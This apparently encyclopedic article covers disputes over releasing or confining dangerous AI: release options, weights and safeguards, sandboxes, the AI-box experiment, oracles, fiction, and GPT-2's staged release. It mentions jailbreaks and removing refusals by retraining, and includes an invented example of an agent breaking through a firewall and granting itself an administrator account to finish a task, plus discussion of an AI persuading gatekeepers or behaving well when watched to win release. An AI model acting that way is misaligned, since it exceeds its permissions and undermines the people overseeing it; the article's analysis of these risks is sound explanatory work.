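# Public controversy over releasing or confining a dangerous AI system

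## What releasing and confining an AI system mean

Disputes over releasing or confining an AI system arise when its developer or an outsider considers it dangerous. The parties argue about who may use it, on what conditions, and sometimes whether it should run at all. Language models have prompted such disputes since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Most recent disputes concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "Release" and "confine" each cover several different acts. For example, a developer can release a system without giving anyone a copy, or keep it from the public while running it with few limits on the company's own network.

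### Models, weights and safeguards

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots run on such models, as do agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The model learns to pick its words through training, without anyone writing the rules. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections, each with a strength called its weight. During training the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI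 Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage adjusts the weights further so that the model gives useful answers and declines some requests.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At one byte per weight, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model requires more expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the chips alone cost at least $200,000, though much smaller models run on a personal computer. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without asking permission.

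Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights. Others, such as classifiers, usually run beside the main model on the developer's servers. Classifiers are smaller models that read requests and answers and block some of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the safeguards fail, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a play. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusals but not the developer's classifiers, and may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove the refusals. Training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

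Outsiders learn about most of this from the system card, the developer's own published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. How far others can check that report depends on how the developer releases the model.

### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out six options for releasing a model, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. People often argue as if "open" and "closed" were the only two. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

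| Step | Who can use the system | Who can study it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, or some of them | The developer alone | Nothing has left the company |
| Staged | A circle that widens at each stage | Often research partners first, then others | Yes, until a stage hands out the weights |
| Hosted | People who type into an app or website | Outsiders, by trying inputs and reading outputs | Yes, by switching the service off |
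| Through an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Customers and the programs they write | Outsiders, with large batches of tests and sometimes some retraining | Yes, by cancelling access |
| Downloadable | Anyone with the file and the hardware | Outsiders, down to the weights themselves | No |
| Fully open | The same people | Outsiders, with the training data and code as well | No |

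"Fully closed" in the first row means that people outside the company cannot use the model. The company may still be using it extensively, which is called internal deployment. In the extreme case, the public does not know that the model exists.

Staged release is really a schedule. The developer makes the system available in steps, by size, by feature or by group of users, and reviews what happened before taking the next one. The pauses give time to watch for abuse and to do research, which in Solaiman's judgment generally takes several weeks and sometimes years. A schedule can stop anywhere in the table or run through most of it. With GLM-5.3, as Tse and colleagues describe it, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last, after the safety evaluations. (GLM is Z.AI's own model series, so this is a developer describing its own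 conduct.)

Solaiman treats restricted access, which limits use to selected organisations or people, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosting, an API or downloads. Its opposite is general availability, where any customer may sign up. Restriction works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can see who is using it and close accounts. It is unreliable for downloads, because an approved recipient can send the file on. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers began its release with hosted access. Solaiman still considers restricting access useful because it makes sharing harder even where it cannot prevent it.

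The table shows that outsiders can check a developer's claims most thoroughly at the steps the developer cannot reverse, which makes these decisions hard. Some research into how a model works inside requires the weights and cannot be done by typing questions into a website. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for deciding on open weights tier by tier, describes the result of publishing them as "permanent and widely distributed access". Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their own pages. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual abusers, but it does little to stop a determined person who finds another copy. A developer that hosts its model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the publisher of open weights can only offer a new version and hope that people install it.

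"Yes" in the last column also has limits. Switching off a service ends future use, but any attack program the model has already written still works. A competitor may also have trained its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used it to make highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, though it needs a reasonably good model to start from.

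"Anyone" in the row for downloads is an overstatement on the first day, because the chips needed to run the largest models cost more than most people can afford. Solaiman and colleagues insist for this reason on separating release from usable access. But this barrier is weaker than the price of chips suggests. A user can rent computers by the hour, and a skilled team can strip out the refusals and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run without any special skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge open weights by the worst that a well-equipped outsider could get out of them, and should treat them as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted model. A further question is marginal risk, which is how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

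### Two senses of confinement

All of the steps above limit people, by controlling who may question a model and who monitors them. Confinement can also mean limiting the system itself, including which files it can read and whether it can use the internet, run programs, spend money or send messages. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop a system from reaching anything outside it.

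Bengio and colleagues split this second matter into access and permissions. Access covers the channels a system can use to affect the world, such as a network connection. Permissions are the acts its operators have authorised, such as making a payment or opening an account. Bengio and colleagues also consider the importance of whatever the system is connected to, since the same mistake does more harm in a power grid than in a shop's help desk. An agent with a cloud account could start new computers and copy itself to them, if it were capable of that, whereas a customer service chatbot built on the same model could not.

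The two kinds of confinement vary independently. A chatbot with a hundred million users may be able to do nothing except display text to them, while a model the public has never heard of may be writing code inside its developer's network, with passwords to the company's servers. The unreleased model is more confined in who can use it but much less confined in what it can reach. A developer's assurance that it has not released a system therefore doesn't address concerns about what that system can reach.

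A sandbox is also harder to build than it sounds. Like other software, it has flaws, and engineers deliberately leave openings in it because a system that can't fetch or send anything is of little use for most work.

### Misuse and loss of control

The two senses of confinement address two different dangers. Misuse is harm done by people who use the system for a bad purpose. Loss of control is harm that comes from what the system itself does against its developers' or users' wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts dangers by who the adversary is, because the countermeasures depend on it. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in what the paper calls misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely enough to include habits picked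 up in training. It puts harm that the system causes unknowingly in a separate category, mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Others use the term more broadly, to include a system that breaks out of a test environment even if its operators stop it an hour later.

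An invented example shows why a measure against misuse may not help against loss of control. A developer has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. To keep criminals from using it, the developer gives access only to the security teams of forty hospitals, checks every user's identity, and runs a classifier that blocks requests to attack other people's machines. An engineer at one of the hospitals, who means no harm, asks the system to fix a failed backup by morning. The backup failed because the storage supplier's firewall is blocking the connection. The system finds a flaw in the firewall, breaks through it, and creates an administrator's account for itself so that nothing interrupts the job.

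The identity check correctly confirmed who the engineer was, and the classifier checked a request about backups. Every safeguard examined the person or the request, and there was nothing wrong with either. Confinement in the second sense might have prevented the break-in, for example through passwords that work only inside the hospital, a sandbox with no route to the supplier, or a rule that a human approves each new connection.

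A sandboxed model can also cause harm if the public can use it. Suppose the developer keeps the model in a perfect sandbox but lets anyone use it through a chat window. A thief could ask for a program that breaks into a particular bank, copy the answer from the screen and run it at home. The bank would lose its money even though the model never left the sandbox.

Some measures protect against both dangers. Shah and colleagues list monitoring and limits on access under each, and good security around the weights would hinder both a thief and a system that tried to copy itself out. Other measures may reduce one danger while increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current techniques for alignment, the work of making a system act as people intend, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a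 criminal too. The paper suggests that better techniques might avoid this tradeoff, and that such methods may be worth using even if the tradeoff can't be avoided.

The effect of publishing a model's weights on loss of control is less clear than the effect on misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open weights worsen it compared with closed release. That is reasonable given how little evidence there is, but if a published model did turn out to act against its users' wishes, nobody could correct every copy.

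### Who can decide

The developer normally decides first, and often alone, because it holds the weights, writes the terms of use and runs the servers. Within the company, managers usually make the decision, and the board of directors can overrule or replace them. But directors often work part-time and depend on what management tells them, as *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes. The paper also examines ethics boards, which could review each release and, if their charters allowed it, veto or delay one. Such boards can be fragile. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it. People outside the company have the least information to act on when a system is deployed internally, since they may not know there is a decision to make.

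A cloud host, the company that rents out the computers a model runs on, controls access through its contract. It can refuse a customer, stop offering a model or cut off the machines. It can stop a service that depends on its own data centres, but not a copy that somebody runs elsewhere.

Governments can require tests before release, forbid exports, or order a company to suspend a service, as far as their laws allow. They can also bargain as large customers. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legally required.

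A court acts when somebody brings a case. It can temporarily forbid a release, award damages afterwards, or set aside a government's order. It can also enforce a licence, which states what users may do with a model. Some publishers of weights use licences that prohibit particular harmful uses, giving the owner grounds to sue users who break the terms. Solaiman doubts that this achieves much for downloadable models, because the model runs on someone else's computer and the owner has to find out about a prohibited use before it can sue.

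## Confined machines in thought experiments and fiction

Anyone who decides whether to release a confined AI system, such as a manager, minister or judge, can be persuaded. If the system became far better at persuasion than any lobbyist, that person might be the weakest part of its confinement. Programmers and philosophers have argued over this possibility since at least 2002. Novelists and film-makers began telling stories about machines escaping their makers' control decades earlier.

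### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, often heard people propose keeping an AI on sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He answered that a mind far above the human level would talk its way out. The people he argued with could not imagine any words that would persuade them to release it, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself.

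In the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper who alone can release it. The gatekeeper may firmly decide in advance not to release the AI, and if he hasn't released it by the end, the AI player pays him a small sum. Nathan Russell released Yudkowsky, who played the AI, in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same that July with $20 at stake.

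The players had agreed on only two rules beforehand, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol after the second game. Under it, the AI's player may use any argument, including dishonest ones, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking. A release counts only if he grants it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words by mistake doesn't count. Neither player may reveal more than the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy to stop outsiders from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have refused to release the AI.

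People then began to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and stopped with three wins in five games.

A single honest win is enough to contradict the claim that nothing anyone types could persuade a determined gatekeeper to give in, but five games give almost no idea how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would fit any underlying success rate from about 15% to 95% (the 95% confidence interval). Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured boxing an AI and said they could not imagine giving in, though he relaxed it for the later players, who had put up money. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

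Secrecy also makes the wins hard to interpret. A gatekeeper might give in because he came to believe release was right within the story, because he was curious, or because $10 is not much to lose. Yudkowsky's two losses at higher stakes fit the suspicion that the early gatekeepers had too little at risk, though three games are too few to settle the question. A large cash prize also distorts the game, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when he thinks release would be right. Hal Finney, one of Yudkowsky's readers, suggested publishing a conversation with the gatekeeper before each game so that third parties could judge how committed he was. This would have made a win more informative without revealing the method.

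In other respects the rules favour the gatekeeper. He has to hold out for an evening, while a real laboratory would have to hold out for years, and his opponent is only human. If a human can win under these conditions, that is some evidence that a much more capable machine could too. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the wins can be trusted. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half and argues that this is hard to reconcile with everyday life. On its account, the world ought to look different if a few hours of typing could undo a firm commitment in someone who can always win by saying no.

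Researchers have since measured machine persuasion directly, though on much easier targets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described one such experiment in his newsletter in 2025 (*Import AI 414*). He reported that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at leading people towards both correct and false answers. This supports the premise that text from a machine can sway people. But someone who changes an answer in an experiment has made no prior commitment and isn't guarding anything, so the result doesn't carry over to a gatekeeper who expects an attempt at persuasion.

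### Leakproof worlds and oracles

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examines the idea that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent ones, causing a rapid rise in intelligence. He suggests building the early systems inside a simulated world, watching how they behave, and connecting them to our world only if they turn out to be benign. In the ideal case, which he calls the leakproof singularity, nothing gets out of the simulation. He had presented the idea at a conference in 2009, and a listener's report, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his maxims. One is "no red pills", a reference to the pill that takes people out of the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

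Chalmers then argues that his own ideal, a truly leakproof singularity, is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system is useful only if it affects us, so we must at least observe it, and observing it lets information pass from its world into ours. The builders will also keep some means of giving the system more access if they choose to. If the system can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure if released. An AI++ that understood human psychology well enough would know which messages lead to access.

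In his view, the builders would have to keep information about people from reaching the system, as well as cut off conversation with it. An AI++ with access to human texts could use them to model much of our psychology and, under observation, behave in whatever way would lead us to release it. This condition matters more today than it did in 2010, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. A laboratory can still confine such a model in other ways, but the model has already learned about people before its first test.

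Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds as a precaution for the early stages. A system at or somewhat above the human level may be unable to do what an AI++ could, and observing it in isolation is "almost certainly safer" than giving it a body. If it passes, the builders can remove barriers one at a time, starting by allowing limited communication. This is close to a staged release in which each stage is defined by what the system can reach.

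The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought the whole discussion absurd. In a reply on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he asked why nobody would simply unplug the machines. Chalmers wrote in the paper that if the systems are conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide, so he would rather slow the simulation down. Whether or not the systems are conscious, unplugging them works only if the people at the switch want to use it, and a useful or persuasive system gives them reasons not to.

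In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined a narrower design called an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered precautions that limit what the oracle can do or learn, such as physical isolation and strict rules for the people who talk to it, and others that shape its motivations. They found serious difficulties even with this design, and expected an oracle to be generally safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

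*Oracle AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes an objection to oracles. Very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so it needs some process to select the correct ones, and that process already pursues a goal. A system that pursues accurate answers might benefit from more computing power or data, which would make the line between answering and acting less clear than the definition of an oracle suggests. This doesn't mean every question-answering program would try to acquire these resources, but calling one an oracle doesn't guarantee that it won't.

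### How strong is the dilemma?

These arguments share a core, which becomes easier to test when laid out in order:

1. If nobody ever sees a system's output, the system is useless.
2. If people see the output and use it, it changes what they do.
3. People control whether the system stays confined.
4. A capable enough system, if it aimed at release, could choose outputs that lead them to release it.
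5. So a capable enough system that aims at release can't be both useful and securely confined.

The first three statements are hard to dispute. Nearly all the difficulty is in the fourth, because influence varies in degree. A weather forecast changes what people do, but no forecast has ever persuaded anyone to hand over the keys to a laboratory. Even if every useful output has some influence, it may not have enough to do that.

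The most direct reply is therefore to make the output very small. If the system may answer only yes or no, the operators can work out beforehand what they would do after each answer. Twenty such answers can form 2²⁰ different sequences, a little over a million, which is too many to prepare for one by one. That is still far fewer than a free conversation allows, and the operators choose the questions. But most of what people want from an AI doesn't fit into a yes or a no, and a false "yes" to the question whether a drug is safe could do great harm even if the system stays confined.

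Some longer answers require little trust in the system. If it produces a mathematical proof written for a proof checker, a small program can verify each step, and a person need not find the argument convincing. No such program exists for a business strategy or a new medicine.

Another reply is to divide the authority to release the system rather than restricting its output. A laboratory can separate the people who read the system's answers from those who can release it, and can require several people to approve a release. Yudkowsky's protocol deliberately excludes this. It gives one gatekeeper full authority, forbids him to consult anyone, and mentions committees only in a list of variants for others to try. His wins therefore provide no evidence about a laboratory that divides the authority. Chalmers would answer that an AI++ could also get past a committee, but nobody can test that because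 no such system exists.

The fourth statement also assumes a system that aims at release. Chalmers admits that speaking of a machine's desires may be "a sort of anthropomorphism" but adopts the idea as a working assumption. People who doubt it will find the dilemma less pressing, though they would need a way to show that a particular system has no such aim. Watching it in a box may not show this, because an AI that expected observers to reward good behaviour would behave well.

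Taken together, the replies leave the argument strong for a superintelligence but much weaker for less capable systems. For systems nearer to the human level, a narrow channel and divided authority substantially improve safety and reduce usefulness. The dilemma may also focus attention on the wrong escape route. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, described in a later section, did not require a gatekeeper's consent. And a developer may release a system without being persuaded to, because it is worth more outside the box. Chalmers notes that many of the benefits of AI+ may come from the very access that confinement denies, and that financial or military competition may push developers to ignore such constraints.

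### The same choice in five stories

Fiction has worked through most of these possibilities, including several that the philosophers leave out.

| Work | Who holds the machine | Who wants it free | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | The US government, inside a sealed mountain | Colossus itself, once it detects a Soviet counterpart | The two machines join and rule by nuclear threat |
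| *WarGames* (film, 1983) | The US military's air defence command, NORAD | Nobody; a teenager gets in by accident | The computer almost starts a nuclear war, then gives up the game |
| *Neuromancer* (novel by William Gibson, 1984) | A rich family, under the eye of a special police force | The AI called Wintermute, with people it recruits | It merges with its twin, and human life goes on much as before |
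| *Ex Machina* (film, 2014) | The founder of a search company, in his remote house | The robot Ava, and the employee who tests her | The founder dies, and Ava leaves the employee locked in |
| *Person of Interest* (television series, 2011–2016) | The US government, though its builder has sealed it | A hacker called Root, and in the end the builder | A rival system without limits gains the upper hand, and the builder lifts his own machine's restrictions |

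In *Colossus*, the builders seal the computer off from people so that no enemy or frightened politician can interfere with its control of nuclear weapons. They regard this as the design's great safety feature, but it also prevents them from stopping Colossus when it begins to give orders. In *WarGames*, the military has replaced the officers who turn the launch keys with a computer. When a general wants to cut its power, an engineer warns him that the missile silos would treat the shutdown as the destruction of headquarters and launch. In both films, the answer to Pigliucci's question about the plug is that people had made themselves depend on the machine before they had any reason to fear it.

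The computer in *WarGames* plays war games, as it was built to do, but it is connected to real missiles. It has no face or body, it doesn't want to leave, and nobody wants to free it. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, its operators have got the permissions wrong. This makes the film a better match for some present-day worries than stories in which a machine longs for freedom.

*Ex Machina* comes closest to the AI-box experiment. The employee believes he is judging whether Ava is conscious, but learns late in the film that his employer has been testing whether she could get him to help her escape. As in Yudkowsky's protocol, there is one gatekeeper, and the employer chose him for his weaknesses. The film also gives the audience good reason to want Ava free, because the employer is a bully who has dismantled earlier models. Yudkowsky's game leaves out what people might owe the AI in the box,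 and Chalmers touches on this only when he mentions genocide.

In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the law limits how far AIs may grow, and a police force named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing watches for any that try to exceed their licences. The hero commits a crime by helping one of them. The feared release succeeds but changes very little for human beings, which happens in none of the other four stories. A reader could take this as a warning against assuming that an escaped machine would care enough about us to rule us.

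The Machine in *Person of Interest* is an oracle with a very narrow output. It watches everyone in order to predict violence, but it gives its users only a number that identifies a person, without revealing whether that person will be the victim or the killer. Its builder, Harold Finch, limited it this way because he feared what a government would do with more information. As a result, his team has to investigate each case itself and sometimes guesses wrong. Finch's restrictions are sensible while he has the only machine, but they become a handicap when a competitor switches on a system with no such limits.

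Writers often let confined machines escape because the escape gives the story a plot, so the frequency of escapes in fiction does not indicate how likely a real one is.

### Two presidents at Camp David

In at least one case, a film led a president to ask about the security of real computers, which makes these stories more relevant to disputes over real systems. Kaplan (2016), a journalist and historian of cyber warfare, reconstructed the case in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, a New York Times article based on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the following night. The next Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. Kaplan reports that Reagan asked whether anyone else had seen the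 film, described the plot, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the most sensitive American computers. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

Kaplan traces a series of memos and studies from that question to NSDD-145, a directive that Reagan signed 15 months later, on 17 September 1984. *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), as the directive is titled, opens by describing the growth of computing and telecommunications and the security problems that came with it.

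The dates fit and Kaplan's sources are good, but the case rests largely on his research. Many later retellings are more confident but offer no new evidence. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, but it relies on Kaplan for the White House scene, as does TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

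Other documents suggest that the film accelerated work already under way. The CIA's archive holds a 12-page text, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), whose title is almost identical to the directive's and which is catalogued under 1 September 1983. If the date is right, officials had a draft less than three months after the screening. Either Reagan's question moved them unusually fast or some of the work existed before he asked. Congress was also applying pressure. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from the congressional audit office, describes the directive as broadly in line with a House subcommittee's recommendations on computer security. This pressure was not wholly independent of the film either. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced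 By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* recounts that legislators watched clips from *WarGames* at their hearings.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist, had worried since 1967 that a network is only as secure as its least secure part. When the film's screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, consulted him, he told them that the risks in their story were real, according to *Nervous System*, an account of Hollywood and cybersecurity by the consultancy BRG. Through the film, his warning reached a viewer who had the power to order a study of it.

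Reagan asked whether an outsider could get into the computers, which is a question about misuse. *WarGames* is equally about a military that hands its decisions to a machine, but nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that Reagan asked about that.

The story from 2023 is much weaker. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023) on how he came to sign it, mentioned that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden, said that if the president "hadn't already been concerned", it gave him plenty more to worry about. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order.

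Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics who also writes about popular culture, traced the anecdote through the press in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. He points out that it takes up only two short paragraphs of the original Associated Press report, which describes months of meetings. Biden's science advisers had focused on AI at two meetings, and the Cabinet had discussed it at two more. The president had seen fake images of himself and heard that three seconds of a recording are enough to clone a voice. Other outlets then built whole articles on the film, and one headline said Biden had started to take AI seriously after watching it. Drezner found nothing about the order in these articles that the Associated Press had not already reported. He judges the film's role "modest at best", and Reed's use of the word "if" supports that judgment.

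In 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* and asked whether its plot could really happen, which prompted government studies of computer security. When Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023, studies of AI risk already existed, and the film confirmed a worry he already had. Because of this difference, the two cases should not both be cited as proof that films drive technology policy.

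### Stories and public opinion

Effects on the general public are harder to trace than effects on one president. In *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight common narratives of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The hopeful ones included longer lives and freedom from work, and the fearful ones included machines that make people obsolete or rise up against them. Only two of the eight, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. About a quarter of respondents described AI as robots. Many felt they had no influence over how the technology would develop, and attributed that influence to companies, governments or technological progress itself.

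The survey records how people react to these narratives, but it can't show that films taught them to react that way. Someone may fear losing a job to a machine without having seen *Colossus*. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment in the United States, tested the influence of films more directly. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, though that could reflect the kind of person who watches such films. Young and Carpenter also reminded some respondents of the films before asking for their views. The reminder strengthened the effect among the heaviest consumers of science fiction but did little for most other people.

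A common objection to such stories is that they mislead. Isabella Hermann (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that the machines in science fiction are often metaphors for human conflicts, such as oppression or the wish for freedom, and that reading them as forecasts is a mistake. *Ex Machina* is at least as much about men who build women to order as about computing. The stories also reduce the decision to release a system to one genius and one locked door, when a real release involves managers, cloud contracts and thousands of customers. Viewers also learn from them to look for hatred in a machine, when a badly specified task would be enough to cause harm.

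Some critics go further and fear that dramatic scenarios distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry throughout. This is evidence against the distraction claim, at least over the length of a survey. However, a headline is much briefer than a film, and the experiments do not show how years of such stories affect what legislators or journalists pay attention to.

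The stories do get details wrong, but their defenders can still say that a story is useful for raising a question, provided that somebody who knows the subject then answers it. *WarGames* was implausible in many of its details, but it led Reagan to ask a question precise enough for Vessey to investigate, and the answer concerned real computers. Ware had been worried since 1967 and could have given the president the same answer without any film, but Reagan did not ask until 1983.

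## GPT-2, 2019: released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Unlike the machines in the films, GPT-2 could only continue text that somebody gave it. Yet no AI laboratory had before refused to publish its work for safety reasons, according to The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an article by the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang.

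### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (mostly synonymous with weights). OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. The model was largely a bigger version of OpenAI's earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that the model's text could stay coherent for a page or more, though getting a good sample took a few tries. On subjects that come up often online, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

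OpenAI worried that people would use such a program to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). These are all concerns about misuse rather than loss of control.

OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version, with code for generating text, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that some other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that withholding it would reduce the number who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which faced a similar decision over Claude Mythos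 Preview in 2026.

### From "not sure" to "too dangerous"

The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", came from the press coverage and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was impressed by the model, called one such headline "overwrought".

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. According to the technology site The Next Web, about half of the email described GPT-2 and half discussed the ethics of releasing AI models in general. A journalist on deadline could easily combine the two into a story about a dangerous system. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they were mostly concerned about text generators as a class. They had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe, but had not known it to be dangerous.

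The doubt was also easy to miss. It comes near the end of the announcement, after the sample texts and tables of scores, whereas OpenAI says in the opening paragraphs that it is withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications". Because of the embargo, the stories all appeared on the same day, and many readers saw only the headlines. The Next Web considered most of the reporting under those headlines quite deep.

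Many researchers were annoyed. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model's results early but no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked both the laboratory and its audience in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He wrote that "the world promptly lost its mind" after OpenAI announced the model with a "puffy press release" that included an animation of dancing text.

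Others called the staged release a publicity stunt. In August 2019, VentureBeat repeated the charge and noted that OpenAI had changed its non-profit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. (Critics made the same charge against Anthropic in 2026.) The embargoed email gives some grounds for suspicion, but a sincerely worried laboratory might have sent it too. OpenAI also admitted that others could rebuild GPT-2, which fits poorly with a plan to make the model look unique.

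### The analogy with security flaws

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, compared the decision with the way computer security researchers handle a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers do not know about or have not yet fixed. Someone who finds such a flaw is expected to help the people affected prepare for it before publishing the details, because publishing at once can let attackers do enormous damage. Howard did not want AI researchers to treat publishing without warning as normal.

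The analogy therefore supports a delay, although Howard had set out to make the case for release, which he thought nobody had yet made well. That case rests on the cost of rebuilding the model. Training the earlier GPT had taken a month on eight graphics processors. For a model ten times the size, Howard assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting ten eight-processor servers for that long, at $7.34 an hour each, would cost about $50,000. He doubled this to roughly $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A team willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and train the model for around $20,000.

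A foreign government that wants to disrupt an election can easily spend $100,000, but most of the people it targets cannot. Withholding the model would leave the most dangerous users with the tool and deprive everyone else of it. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and answer it, and that a large community would do this better than a few laboratories. He still could not decide, because release would bring misuse sooner, while withholding would leave people with weaker defences and less understanding of the problem.

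His analogy breaks down over when the delay should end. The owner of flawed software can usually write a fix, and publishing the details does much less harm once users have installed it. There is no such fix for people believing false articles. The nearest equivalents are detection programs, social media rules and public wariness, and none of these is ever finished. A developer who follows the security researchers' custom will know that it should wait, but must choose how long more or less arbitrarily.

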